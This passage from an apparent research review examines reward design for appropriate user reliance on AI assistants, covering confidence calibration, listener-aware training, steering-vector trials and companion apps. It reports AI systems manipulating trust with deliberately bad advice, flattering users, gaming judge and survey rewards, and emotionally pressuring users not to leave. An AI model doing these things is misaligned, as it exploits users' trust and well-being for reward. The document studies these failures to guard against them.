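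The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

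| Test and training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. An error that large can easily lead to the wrong decision for a user whose threshold for relying on an answer is 80%.

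Later attempts have had mixed results. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RLCR and two similar methods improved calibration but made discrimination worse as training went on. The models tried only a few different confidence values per question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. Supervised training beforehand roughly doubled the number of values and improved both calibration and discrimination. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an RLCR-style run on a 14-billion-parameter model whose stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning on these runs, so the result shows only that the method can be hard to get working. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes scoring each confidence against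 the model's confidence on other questions, with a reward for placing right answers above a cut-off and wrong ones below it. This is closer to what a user needs when applying a confidence threshold.

### Training on what a listener decides

RLCR trains the number that the model states. People also judge confidence by tone and detail, so another approach is to reward the model for the decision its listener makes. An early version was LACIE, short for listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played a listener who didn't know the answer. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so that the listener had to accept or reject each response mostly on how confident it sounded. They then trained the first model on pairs of responses, using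 this ranking:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Five people judged the model's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. After training, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17 out of just under 80, a drop of 47%, while the number of right answers they accepted fell from 31 to 30. Part of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In automated tests, the share of questions it declined rose from under 1% to about 25%, although none of its training examples showed it declining.

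The model also learned to add more detail and to sound more authoritative when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave December with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that users may find this rude. The example also shows that the training taught the model to raise and lower acceptance of its answers through tone. This helps the user as long as the tone matches the model's accuracy, but the same skill would be just as effective at getting wrong answers accepted.

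In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial listener with one trained on people's decisions. Visitors to a research website read short texts and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them, using hints from a language model about what to look for. These hints were almost useless at first, since people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers used 21,263 of these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely a reader is to decide correctly, given a text and its hints. They then trained a model to write hints that raised this predicted probability.

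In a new experiment with 693 people, accuracy was an estimated 63.7% with these hints. It was only 55.1% when the researchers fitted the simulator to decisions by a language model playing the participants instead of real people's decisions, and 51.0% when they trained on another AI's opinion of which hints were better. As with simulated trust, a language model was a poor substitute for people, partly because it was much better at the task than they were.

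The reward depends only on whether the reader decides correctly, so it can reward a hint that teaches the reader something or one that gives away the answer. The hints were not supposed to give a verdict, but Shu and colleagues note that the wording can imply one. For example, calling "pumped but pretty nervous too" a neatly balanced contrast suggests that a machine wrote it, while calling it informal and emotional suggests that a person did. A developer who wants users to judge better on their own would have to test them afterwards without hints.

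### How people respond to confident wording

A listener model also has to fit the people who will use the assistant. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw hard geography questions in English and in the other language, together with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Separately, the researchers measured how often three models were wrong when they used strongly confident wording:

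| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when it uses it | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B is wrong when it uses it | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often a person will rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate for GPT-4o is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese, and for the smaller Llama model it is 25% and 55%. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from a general knowledge test, and the calculation assumes that people are equally likely to follow right and wrong answers.

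Following an answer that turns out to be wrong can still be a good decision. When GPT-4o sounded certain in English, it was right 89% of the time, so a user with the kitchen threshold of 80% should have followed every such answer. By that standard, the participants who looked up a third of these answers relied on the model too little. When the Llama model used the same wording, they should have checked every answer.

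The Japanese results matter most for training. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but participants took hedges less seriously in Japanese and relied more on answers that contained them. If a developer trained an assistant against an English-speaking listener and then translated its wording, users in Japan would therefore rely on it too much. Leaving out confident phrases doesn't help either, because people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of certainty or uncertainty.

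In ordinary use, people don't press a button marked "rely". Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of reliance in mouse and keyboard records. They gave 77 people three tasks: ranking survival equipment, summarising an article and planning a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, and measured over-reliance by how far these affected people's final work. They then grouped similar stretches of activity and found five patterns:

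- People who relied heavily on the chatbot in the trip task copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- Careful users often read the task before turning to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, heavy users went back to the chatbot for each item, while careful users read its answer once and then finished the ranking alone.
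- Heavy users moved roughly around the article summary and pasted long passages, while careful users edited specific places.
- Some heavy users paused and seemed to have doubts, asked the chatbot about them, and then accepted its wrong answer anyway.

These signs could help a developer decide when to show a warning, but they would make a poor reward. All the measured answers contained planted errors, so the study can't show what appropriate reliance looks like when the chatbot is right. Copying a correct list of tiles is efficient, so a reward for less copying would have the same flaw as a penalty on all reliance. The assistant could also earn that reward by making its answers awkward to copy.

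### When trust itself is part of the reward

Robotics researchers have studied planners that predict and account for how much a person trusts them. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. The team loses points for injuries and wasted time. The person's trust rises when a recommendation proves right and falls by twice as much when one proves wrong.

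The researchers gave the robot one of two assumptions about people who distrust it. The first was that these people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. The second was that they do the opposite of what it recommends, which the researchers call reverse psychology. A robot with the second assumption can get a distrustful person to do the right thing by recommending the wrong one. It does best when people either trust it strongly or distrust it strongly, because it can then predict what they will do. When trust was near the middle, the robot therefore gave bad recommendations to lower it. The robot's reward didn't include trust, so the incentive to influence trust came entirely from its effect on what the person did.

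To correct this, Guo, Shi and Yang added a bonus for recommendations that raise trust. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The table shows the average mission score when trust starts low, the robot's sensors are accurate, and the robot assumes that people who don't trust it will do the opposite of what it recommends. Scores nearer zero are better.

| What distrustful people really do | No trust bonus | Trust bonus |
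|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the advice | −768 | −833 |
| Ignore the advice | −809 | −763 |

The bonus lowered the team's score when the robot's assumptions about people were correct, because manipulating them had worked. It raised the score when those assumptions were wrong, because the manipulation had backfired. If trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score.

In this simulation, the only way to win trust is to give a correct recommendation, so the trust bonus in effect rewards being right. The result therefore doesn't show that rewarding trust is safe in a chatbot. In the three-reply case, flattery raises reliance from 50% to 90% without improving any answer, and a trust bonus would increase its lead.

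### Scoring the three replies

In the three-reply case, ideal users follow all the sure answers and none of the unsure ones. The simplest score is the average distance from this ideal. After the plain reply, users are 50 percentage points off for both kinds of answer, which gives 0.5. After the warm reply, they are 10 points off for both, which gives 0.1. After flattery, they are 10 points off for sure answers and 90 points off for unsure ones, which also gives 0.5. The warm reply scores best, but the measure doesn't distinguish the plain reply from flattery.

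The tie arises because the measure treats all mistakes as equally bad. Checking a sure answer loses the user 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, while following an unsure one loses 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend measuring such errors by the value they lose. Measured from the ideal value of 0.75, the plain reply loses 0.25, the warm one 0.05 and flattery 0.33, which ranks all three correctly. Training on these losses at β = 20 from equal shares produces the warm reply 98% of the time. The tie matters more if the model hardly ever writes a warm, informative reply before training. With only the other two replies available, training on distance leaves flattery at 50%, while training on lost value reduces it to 17%.

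A developer will usually want to keep some reward for replies that users like. If they subtract the lost value from the total rating, that loss needs a weight of at least 0.93 for the warm reply to score higher than flattery. Even a large weight doesn't reward the assistant for talking users out of good advice, as a penalty on all reliance would, because checking a sure answer also counts as a loss.

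The ideal used to measure loss has to stay fixed, because otherwise an assistant would score better by making its answers harder to check. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let an AI think for them may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves. Checking then takes more effort. If that effort rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the best that users can achieve falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Measured against 0.65, the loss from flattery is only 0.25, less than before, even though flattered users are slightly worse off. Measured against the original 0.75, the loss rises to 0.35.

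### Advice with no accuracy to match

All of these calculations need q, the chance that an answer is right, but a question such as whether to leave a partner may have no right answer to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, and that it may matter more there because it can shape a person's identity and autonomy.

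A developer could apply the objective only to the factual parts of such a conversation. An assistant can be right or wrong about how long a divorce takes, and users can learn to check that. But the developer then needs another way to score the personal advice. If the score is the user's approval, training again rewards the assistant for winning trust, and it does so where users are least able to tell good advice from bad.

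Emotional reliance fits the objective even less well. A user who spends every evening with a companion chatbot isn't relying on it for answers that can be marked right or wrong, and may know exactly how reliable it is on factual questions. The chatbot could therefore get a perfect score while encouraging the user's attachment.

Even for factual questions, the score depends on what users do, not why they do it. Suppose the assistant flatters the user, then sounds certain about every sure answer and hesitant about every unsure one. If users go by its tone and follow 90% of the sure answers and 10% of the unsure ones, the assistant loses 0.05, the same as the warm reply. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, agree that the goal should be appropriate reliance, but note that a language model can sound confident, warm and empathetic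 without being competent.

When the assistant's tone stops matching its accuracy, users who go by tone lose more than users who learned from the warm reply to look building rules up. Suppose an update makes the assistant sound certain about these rules, though it is still right only 45% of the time. Users who go by tone now follow 90% of the answers and lose 0.63 per answer, while those who learned to look the rules up still follow 10% and lose 0.07.

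Mirsky and colleagues suggest basing statements of confidence on evidence about the specific task and on demonstrated performance. For the kitchen planner, a separate program could display how often past answers about building rules passed a check, so that the model couldn't change the figure to increase its reward. But the model would still write the surrounding text, and could tell the user not to worry about the figure.

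## Turning socioaffective criteria into training targets

Rewards for well-placed reliance don't cover emotional attachment, so a developer also needs criteria for the relationship between user and assistant. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose such criteria in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They define *socioaffective alignment* as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other socially and psychologically.

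### How a relationship changes what the user wants

Carroll and colleagues already model users whose wishes and ratings change. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship can amplify such changes. Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year may want things they would not have wanted without it. They may also feel fond of or indebted to it, and people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

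The argument requires only that the user perceive a relationship, whether or not the assistant feels anything. Kirk and colleagues expect such perceptions to become more common as assistants remember past conversations, adapt to individual users and carry out tasks for them. Memory gives the relationship a history, and adaptation makes the assistant harder to replace.

They call the main danger *social reward hacking*. An AI system does this when it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward but harm the user's long-term well-being. The reward could be a good rating, a longer conversation or more personal information. The system can flatter users or put emotional pressure on them not to leave. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Neither the system nor the user has to intend any of this.

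Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas and link each to a need from Basic Psychological Needs Theory, an account of well-being in psychology:

| Dilemma | Need | How an assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Present wants or long-term well-being | Competence: being able to master things | It does every task on request until the user can no longer do them |
| Accepting help or staying self-determined | Autonomy: making choices that are one's own | It shapes the preferences that it then satisfies |
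| AI companionship or human bonds | Relatedness: belonging and feeling connected | It is so agreeable that the user gets worse at handling conflict with people |

Each dilemma has good outcomes on both sides. An assistant could make a task slightly harder so that the user keeps the skill, but someone who needs the result by noon may just want it done. A chatbot can relieve loneliness but also make a lonely person less likely to seek company.

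These criteria are for judging a relationship, and Kirk and colleagues don't turn them into a reward function. They give no formula for any of the needs and no weights for when those needs conflict, so a developer who wants to train on the criteria has to choose the measurements. They call for studies of real users, formal accounts of when an AI system causally influences a person, and tools that flag harmful patterns early.

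### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by the same lead author, reports randomised trials of how such relationships affect people, with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers controlled the behaviour of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model *relationship-seeking*, meaning that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, confided in users and showed interest in its bond with them. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal.

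A multiplier, λ, set the steering intensity to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used steering rather than prompts because users can persuade a prompted model to drop its role. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned the intensity, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between a month of use and a single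 session are weaker evidence.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Differences are in points on 0–100 scales, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
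| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Wanting its advice between sessions, or acting on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
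| Social health | +0.04 SD (no detectable difference) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their lead in engagingness because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. The researchers call the sadness in the fifth row *separation distress*. The 6-point difference is between groups, averaged over the month. Separation distress also rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

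The health measures came from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect on emotional health over the month ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any such effect was tiny. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this improvement shrank from week to week.

The steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants may therefore have become attached to the model because it agreed with them, and the trials can't separate this from the effect of its friendliness. The researchers also did not measure whether participants' trust was deserved.

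### When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but an addict can crave a drug that they enjoy less and less. In the four-week trial, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time but minded losing them more.

This pattern may be a sign of manipulative cultivation. Attachment between friends also deepens after the novelty fades, but it does so because the friend is still good company. Participants in the trial felt less understood over the weeks, found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, and were no healthier for using them. If attachment grows without any of these benefits, its cause is probably something a worse assistant could supply just as well.

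The sign is not conclusive, because the researchers never varied how good the assistant's advice was. Participants may also have been sad to lose a pleasant, paid routine. And the pattern is a poor guide to individuals. When the researchers sorted people by their own trends, 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, and 45% both wanted and liked it more. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI adds one person to the 23% group for every 23 people exposed to it, or about 4 percentage points, so most people in that group would probably have been in it with a colder model too. The estimate rises to one in 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither.

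A developer can't use this sign to score single replies because it consists of two trends over several weeks. Ratings from the first session, when developers typically collect their comparisons, would reward the relationship-seeking model for its 11-point lead. Waiting a month would reduce the reward but not reverse it, because the model still led by 4 points in the twentieth session. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, but nobody has tested this. The sign is more useful for comparing finished versions of an assistant in a long trial, after which the developer can reject a version or change its reward.

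Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Training on users' ratings would therefore tend to move a model towards the intensity that creates the most attachment, rather than to a gushing extreme that everyone notices. An audit that compared only the neutral model with the most intense one could miss much of the effect. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

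### Written principles with a model as judge

The quickest signal to collect is a judge model's verdict on whether each reply follows a written principle, such as "the reply should help users decide for themselves". The developer gets a score for every turn without waiting for users, and uses it as part of the reward. The score measures whether the reply appears to the judge to follow the principle.

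AI companies already publish principles of this kind. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. By that standard, someone who asks for working code and doesn't want to learn programming may rely on the assistant completely.

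Both companies' principles require a guess about what the user would think after reflection. OpenAI limits how far its models may act on such a guess. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The assistant may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. That would be a problem for a judge model, because telling a warm, informative reply from a flattering one is often difficult.

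In the three-reply case, a small error rate in the judge is enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the developer adds 0.5 to the total rating of each reply that passes. The plain and warm replies pass, which brings their totals to 1.90 and 2.10, while the flattering reply fails and stays at 1.86. After training at β = 20, the model gives the warm reply 97% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of flattering replies contain a phrase such as "but it's your decision", and that the judge always passes them because of it. These replies score 2.36, and after the same training the model gives them 90% of the time. The grader in Sharma and colleagues' audit made a similar mistake when its verdict on identical advice changed with a phrase like "you know best".

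Publishing a principle does not show that a company trains on it. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted by KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and it is still exploring training methods that would help models absorb the principles (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) illustrates the gap between specifications and behaviour with the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released when an earlier version of the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. The audit by Sharma and colleagues suggests that Anthropic's preference model did little to enforce a principle about reliance, though other parts of Claude's training may do more.

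### Tests of emotional reliance written with clinicians

OpenAI has published more about training in its work on emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide that separates healthy engagement from worrying use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The guide also sets out good and bad replies. More than 170 clinicians supported the wider project, which also covered psychosis and suicide. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the models' answers.

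OpenAI states that it used these guides to teach the model and that it trained the model further to reduce unsafe replies. It does not publish the reward or explain how the clinicians' work entered it. Its results do show that the model's behaviour changed:

| Measure for emotional reliance | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August and October 2025 | Compliant replies rose from 50% to 97% |
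| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o and the new GPT-5 | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| OpenAI's estimate for real use | GPT-5 before and after the update | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The figures can't be compared directly because they have different starting points. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the automated test, which the company built from cases its existing models handled badly. Some improvement on such cases is easy to achieve. The addendum also reports that accuracy on a test of factual questions changed little, from 46% to 44%, but it does not measure whether isolated users still found the assistant helpful.

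Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies across the three subjects. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each clinician picks the better verdict about 82% to 87% of the time. A model that passes an automated grader 97% of the time therefore follows one reading of the guide more consistently than clinicians would apply it. Further training against the same grader would mostly fit the model to that grader's way of scoring.

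The test measures how the assistant treats a user who already seems attached. In OpenAI's example, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to the good things people give them, not replace those people, and asks what makes talking to it easier. That may be a good reply, but a model could also learn to attach a sentence about friends to any message that sounds lonely while doing everything else it can to keep the user talking.

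The conversations that create emotional attachment may never trigger the test. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened emotional attachment, and a model can be charming in all the others without failing. In the steering trials, attachment grew through ordinary short conversations, half of them about public policy. A developer who wants to discourage a model from cultivating attachment would have to apply clinicians' criteria to whole conversation histories, starting before the user shows any sign of dependence.

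### Well-being surveys weeks later

A survey can measure changes in the user rather than qualities of the reply. The developer could ask the questions from the steering trials when someone starts using the assistant and again a month later, and reward the model for any improvement. The opt-in well-being mode would use such answers. They address the first dilemma most directly, since they arrive late enough to reflect some long-term effects.

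In the steering trials, however, this reward would have been almost the same for the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, so any added reward for user ratings would favour the relationship-seeking one.

The clearest health difference in the trial was that people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up 0.06 SD worse in emotional health than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. A model rewarded for month-end scores could exploit this difference by changing the subject whenever someone mentions a personal problem. It could also cheer people up just before the survey, because the trials found that mood improved right after a conversation.

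To detect attachment, the developer could add questions about liking and wanting, and reduce the reward only when wanting grows faster than liking. Penalizing all separation distress would also punish benign rapport, since people miss a good teacher too. Users of a commercial assistant might also report no distress until an outage, because the assistant is available every day. To measure this distress, the developer would have to pause access for a random sample of willing users, excluding anyone who depends on the assistant in a crisis.

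### Rewarding what users can do themselves

*Empowerment*, in the technical sense, is the influence that a person's actions have on what happens next. A developer can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it for an assistant that helps someone write a program:

empowerment = I(the person's next action; the future text | the text so far).

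Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the person does. Because it is hard to calculate, the researchers use an upper bound, the *entropy* of the person's next action, which measures how unpredictable that action is. The assistant may as well write a line that is easy to guess, because the person has little influence by typing it. It should stop when the next line is hard to guess, because that line probably involves a decision.

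The method, called Empower, turns this idea into training examples:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows, one word or symbol at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the developer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

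In the simulated experiments η was 0.32, which puts the limit at 80%. If the next four symbols have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 40%, multiplying them in turn gives 98%, 93%, 84% and 34%, so the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Users don't rate the assistant in this procedure, so it can't raise its score by winning their trust. The researchers trained it on 4,138 programming problems, each paired with another language model's attempted solution. They then tested it with a simulated programmer on 554 further problems. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer solved more than twice as many as with the best alternative.

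Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, using a looser threshold. Fourteen participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained one whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. The researchers tested only competitive programming, but they expect the approach to work for other tasks, such as writing. Nobody in the study had a conversation with the assistant or a reason to become attached to it.

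If a developer used the entropy estimate as a reward for conversation, it could favour replies that leave users confused. In the three-reply case, the user's next action is to follow an answer or check it. After the plain reply, users do each half the time for both sure and unsure answers, which gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit. After the warm reply, they follow 90% of sure answers and 10% of unsure ones, so their actions are easier to predict and the entropy is 0.47 bits for each kind of answer. After the flattering reply, they follow 90% of both, which also gives 0.47 bits. The plain reply would therefore earn the highest reward, and the warm and flattering replies would tie. If the developer pooled the two kinds of answer, the plain and warm replies would tie at 1 bit and the flattering reply would score 0.47.

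Measuring the mutual information itself would fix this, since choosing at random between answers one can't judge gives little control over how the kitchen turns out. But an assistant that carries out any instruction would still score well, because it gives its user a lot of influence while it is available, even if the user forgets how to do anything alone. To cover the need for competence, the developer would have to measure what users can achieve after the assistant is gone. Some people also want less control over certain things, like the tired user who asked Claude to decide about lunch.

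### Whose idea of a good life

All of these signals rest on someone's view of how people should live. Clinicians who mark down exclusive attachment to a chatbot, for example, assume that the user has other people to turn to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers interviewed 18 people in the United States who regularly used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of the participants also kept diaries for four weeks. One participant had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another worked remotely, had few contacts and used Claude as a "pseudo friend". A third felt judged by people, even when they weren't judging, but not by the chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that what looks like over-reliance may reflect a lack of other care.

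For such users, rewarding shorter conversations or therapist recommendations could do harm. The assistant would score well by sending them to help they have already tried to get. Ideas about independence and family also differ between cultures, but a single set of criteria would apply to all of a company's users. The clinicians disagreed over about a quarter of replies, which suggests that even professionals from a similar field don't share one standard.

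But many of these users share the concerns behind the criteria. Participants valued the support, but they also described dependence and one-sided validation, and they kept using chatbots partly because the alternatives were worse. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". A developer can respect their choice to use a chatbot without rewarding the chatbot for behavior that makes it harder to leave.

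This reply supports a narrower target than well-being in general. A developer can penalise specific ways of creating attachment, such as pressuring users who want to leave, inventing experiences, and giving praise that any user would get. The penalty would be the same however many friends a user has, and it would not apply to talking with the assistant every evening. It would miss some harm, because a person can become dependent on an honest and considerate assistant. Whether the assistant should then encourage them to spend less time with it depends on what they want from their life, which is another reason to record users' goals in advance.

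## Testing whether an objective can tell rapport from cultivation

A developer who wants to penalise only some ways of creating attachment has to know whether the objective distinguishes them from harmless friendliness. Ordinary conversations are a poor test because flattering replies also tend to be friendly, so an objective that penalised every friendly reply would appear to detect flattery. The developer needs test conversations that are equally warm and differ only in why the user comes to trust the assistant.

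### Matched dialogues

For the kitchen planner, two warm versions of a conversation could greet the user in the same way, admire the same window and make the same comments on the plan. The rapport version then explains which questions the assistant answers reliably. In its place, the cultivation version has a passage of equal length telling the user that they have a rare eye for design and that the two of them make a great team. A third version is plain and contains neither passage. The test has four steps:

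1. Write the three versions for many conversations, covering every main use of the assistant.
2. Have people who don't know the purpose rate the warmth of each version, and discard any set in which the two warm versions differ noticeably.
3. Try the versions on users, giving some of them a reliable assistant and others a worse one, and record which answers they follow.
4. Score all three versions with the objective.

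Step 3 checks that the versions work as the writer intended. Users should follow the worse assistant less often than the better one after the rapport version, but follow both about equally after the cultivation version. Objectives that depend on later events, such as hindsight feedback, also need the data from this step.

The objective passes a set if it scores the rapport version above both of the others. An objective that can't distinguish the two warm versions would score the rapport version higher half of the time. If the true rate is 60%, the developer needs about 200 sets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from random guessing. Unlike a best-of-N audit, this test doesn't require the current model to write both kinds of reply.

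The hard part is deciding what belongs in the cultivation version. Four questions help:

- Would the tactic work as well for an unreliable assistant?
- Does reliance fall when the assistant is wrong?
- Can the user leave freely?
- Would the tactic survive disclosure?

Each of them gives the wrong answer in some cases, so a developer should use all four.

### Unreliable assistants and wrong answers

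Asking whether a tactic would also work for an unreliable assistant is a good test of the compliment about a "rare eye for design", because any assistant, reliable or not, could give that compliment with the same effect.

The question is too strict about ordinary courtesy. Suppose a user mentions that their father has just died and asks about his will. A kind sentence may raise their trust however little the assistant knows about inheritance law. Taken literally, the question counts this as cultivation, but the assistant shouldn't leave the sentence out. It is better to measure whether the kindness makes users follow the legal advice without checking it. If it does, the assistant can keep the condolences and add what the user should confirm with a lawyer.

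Testing whether users rely on the assistant less when it is wrong distinguishes the warm reply from flattery in the three-reply case. After the warm reply, users follow answers the assistant is unsure about far less often than answers it is sure about, but after flattery they follow both equally often.

Planting a single error to see whether users rely on it less misjudges a very good assistant. If 99% of its answers are right and checking is only worthwhile when accuracy is below 80%, users should follow every answer, including the occasional wrong one. They will reasonably rely on the planted error too if it looks like every other answer. The developer should instead lower the accuracy of a whole class of answers, such as those about building rules, and let users see how some earlier ones turned out.

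### Leaving the conversation

Companion apps are the clearest case for asking whether users can leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, used none in its 200 replies.

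The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
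|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

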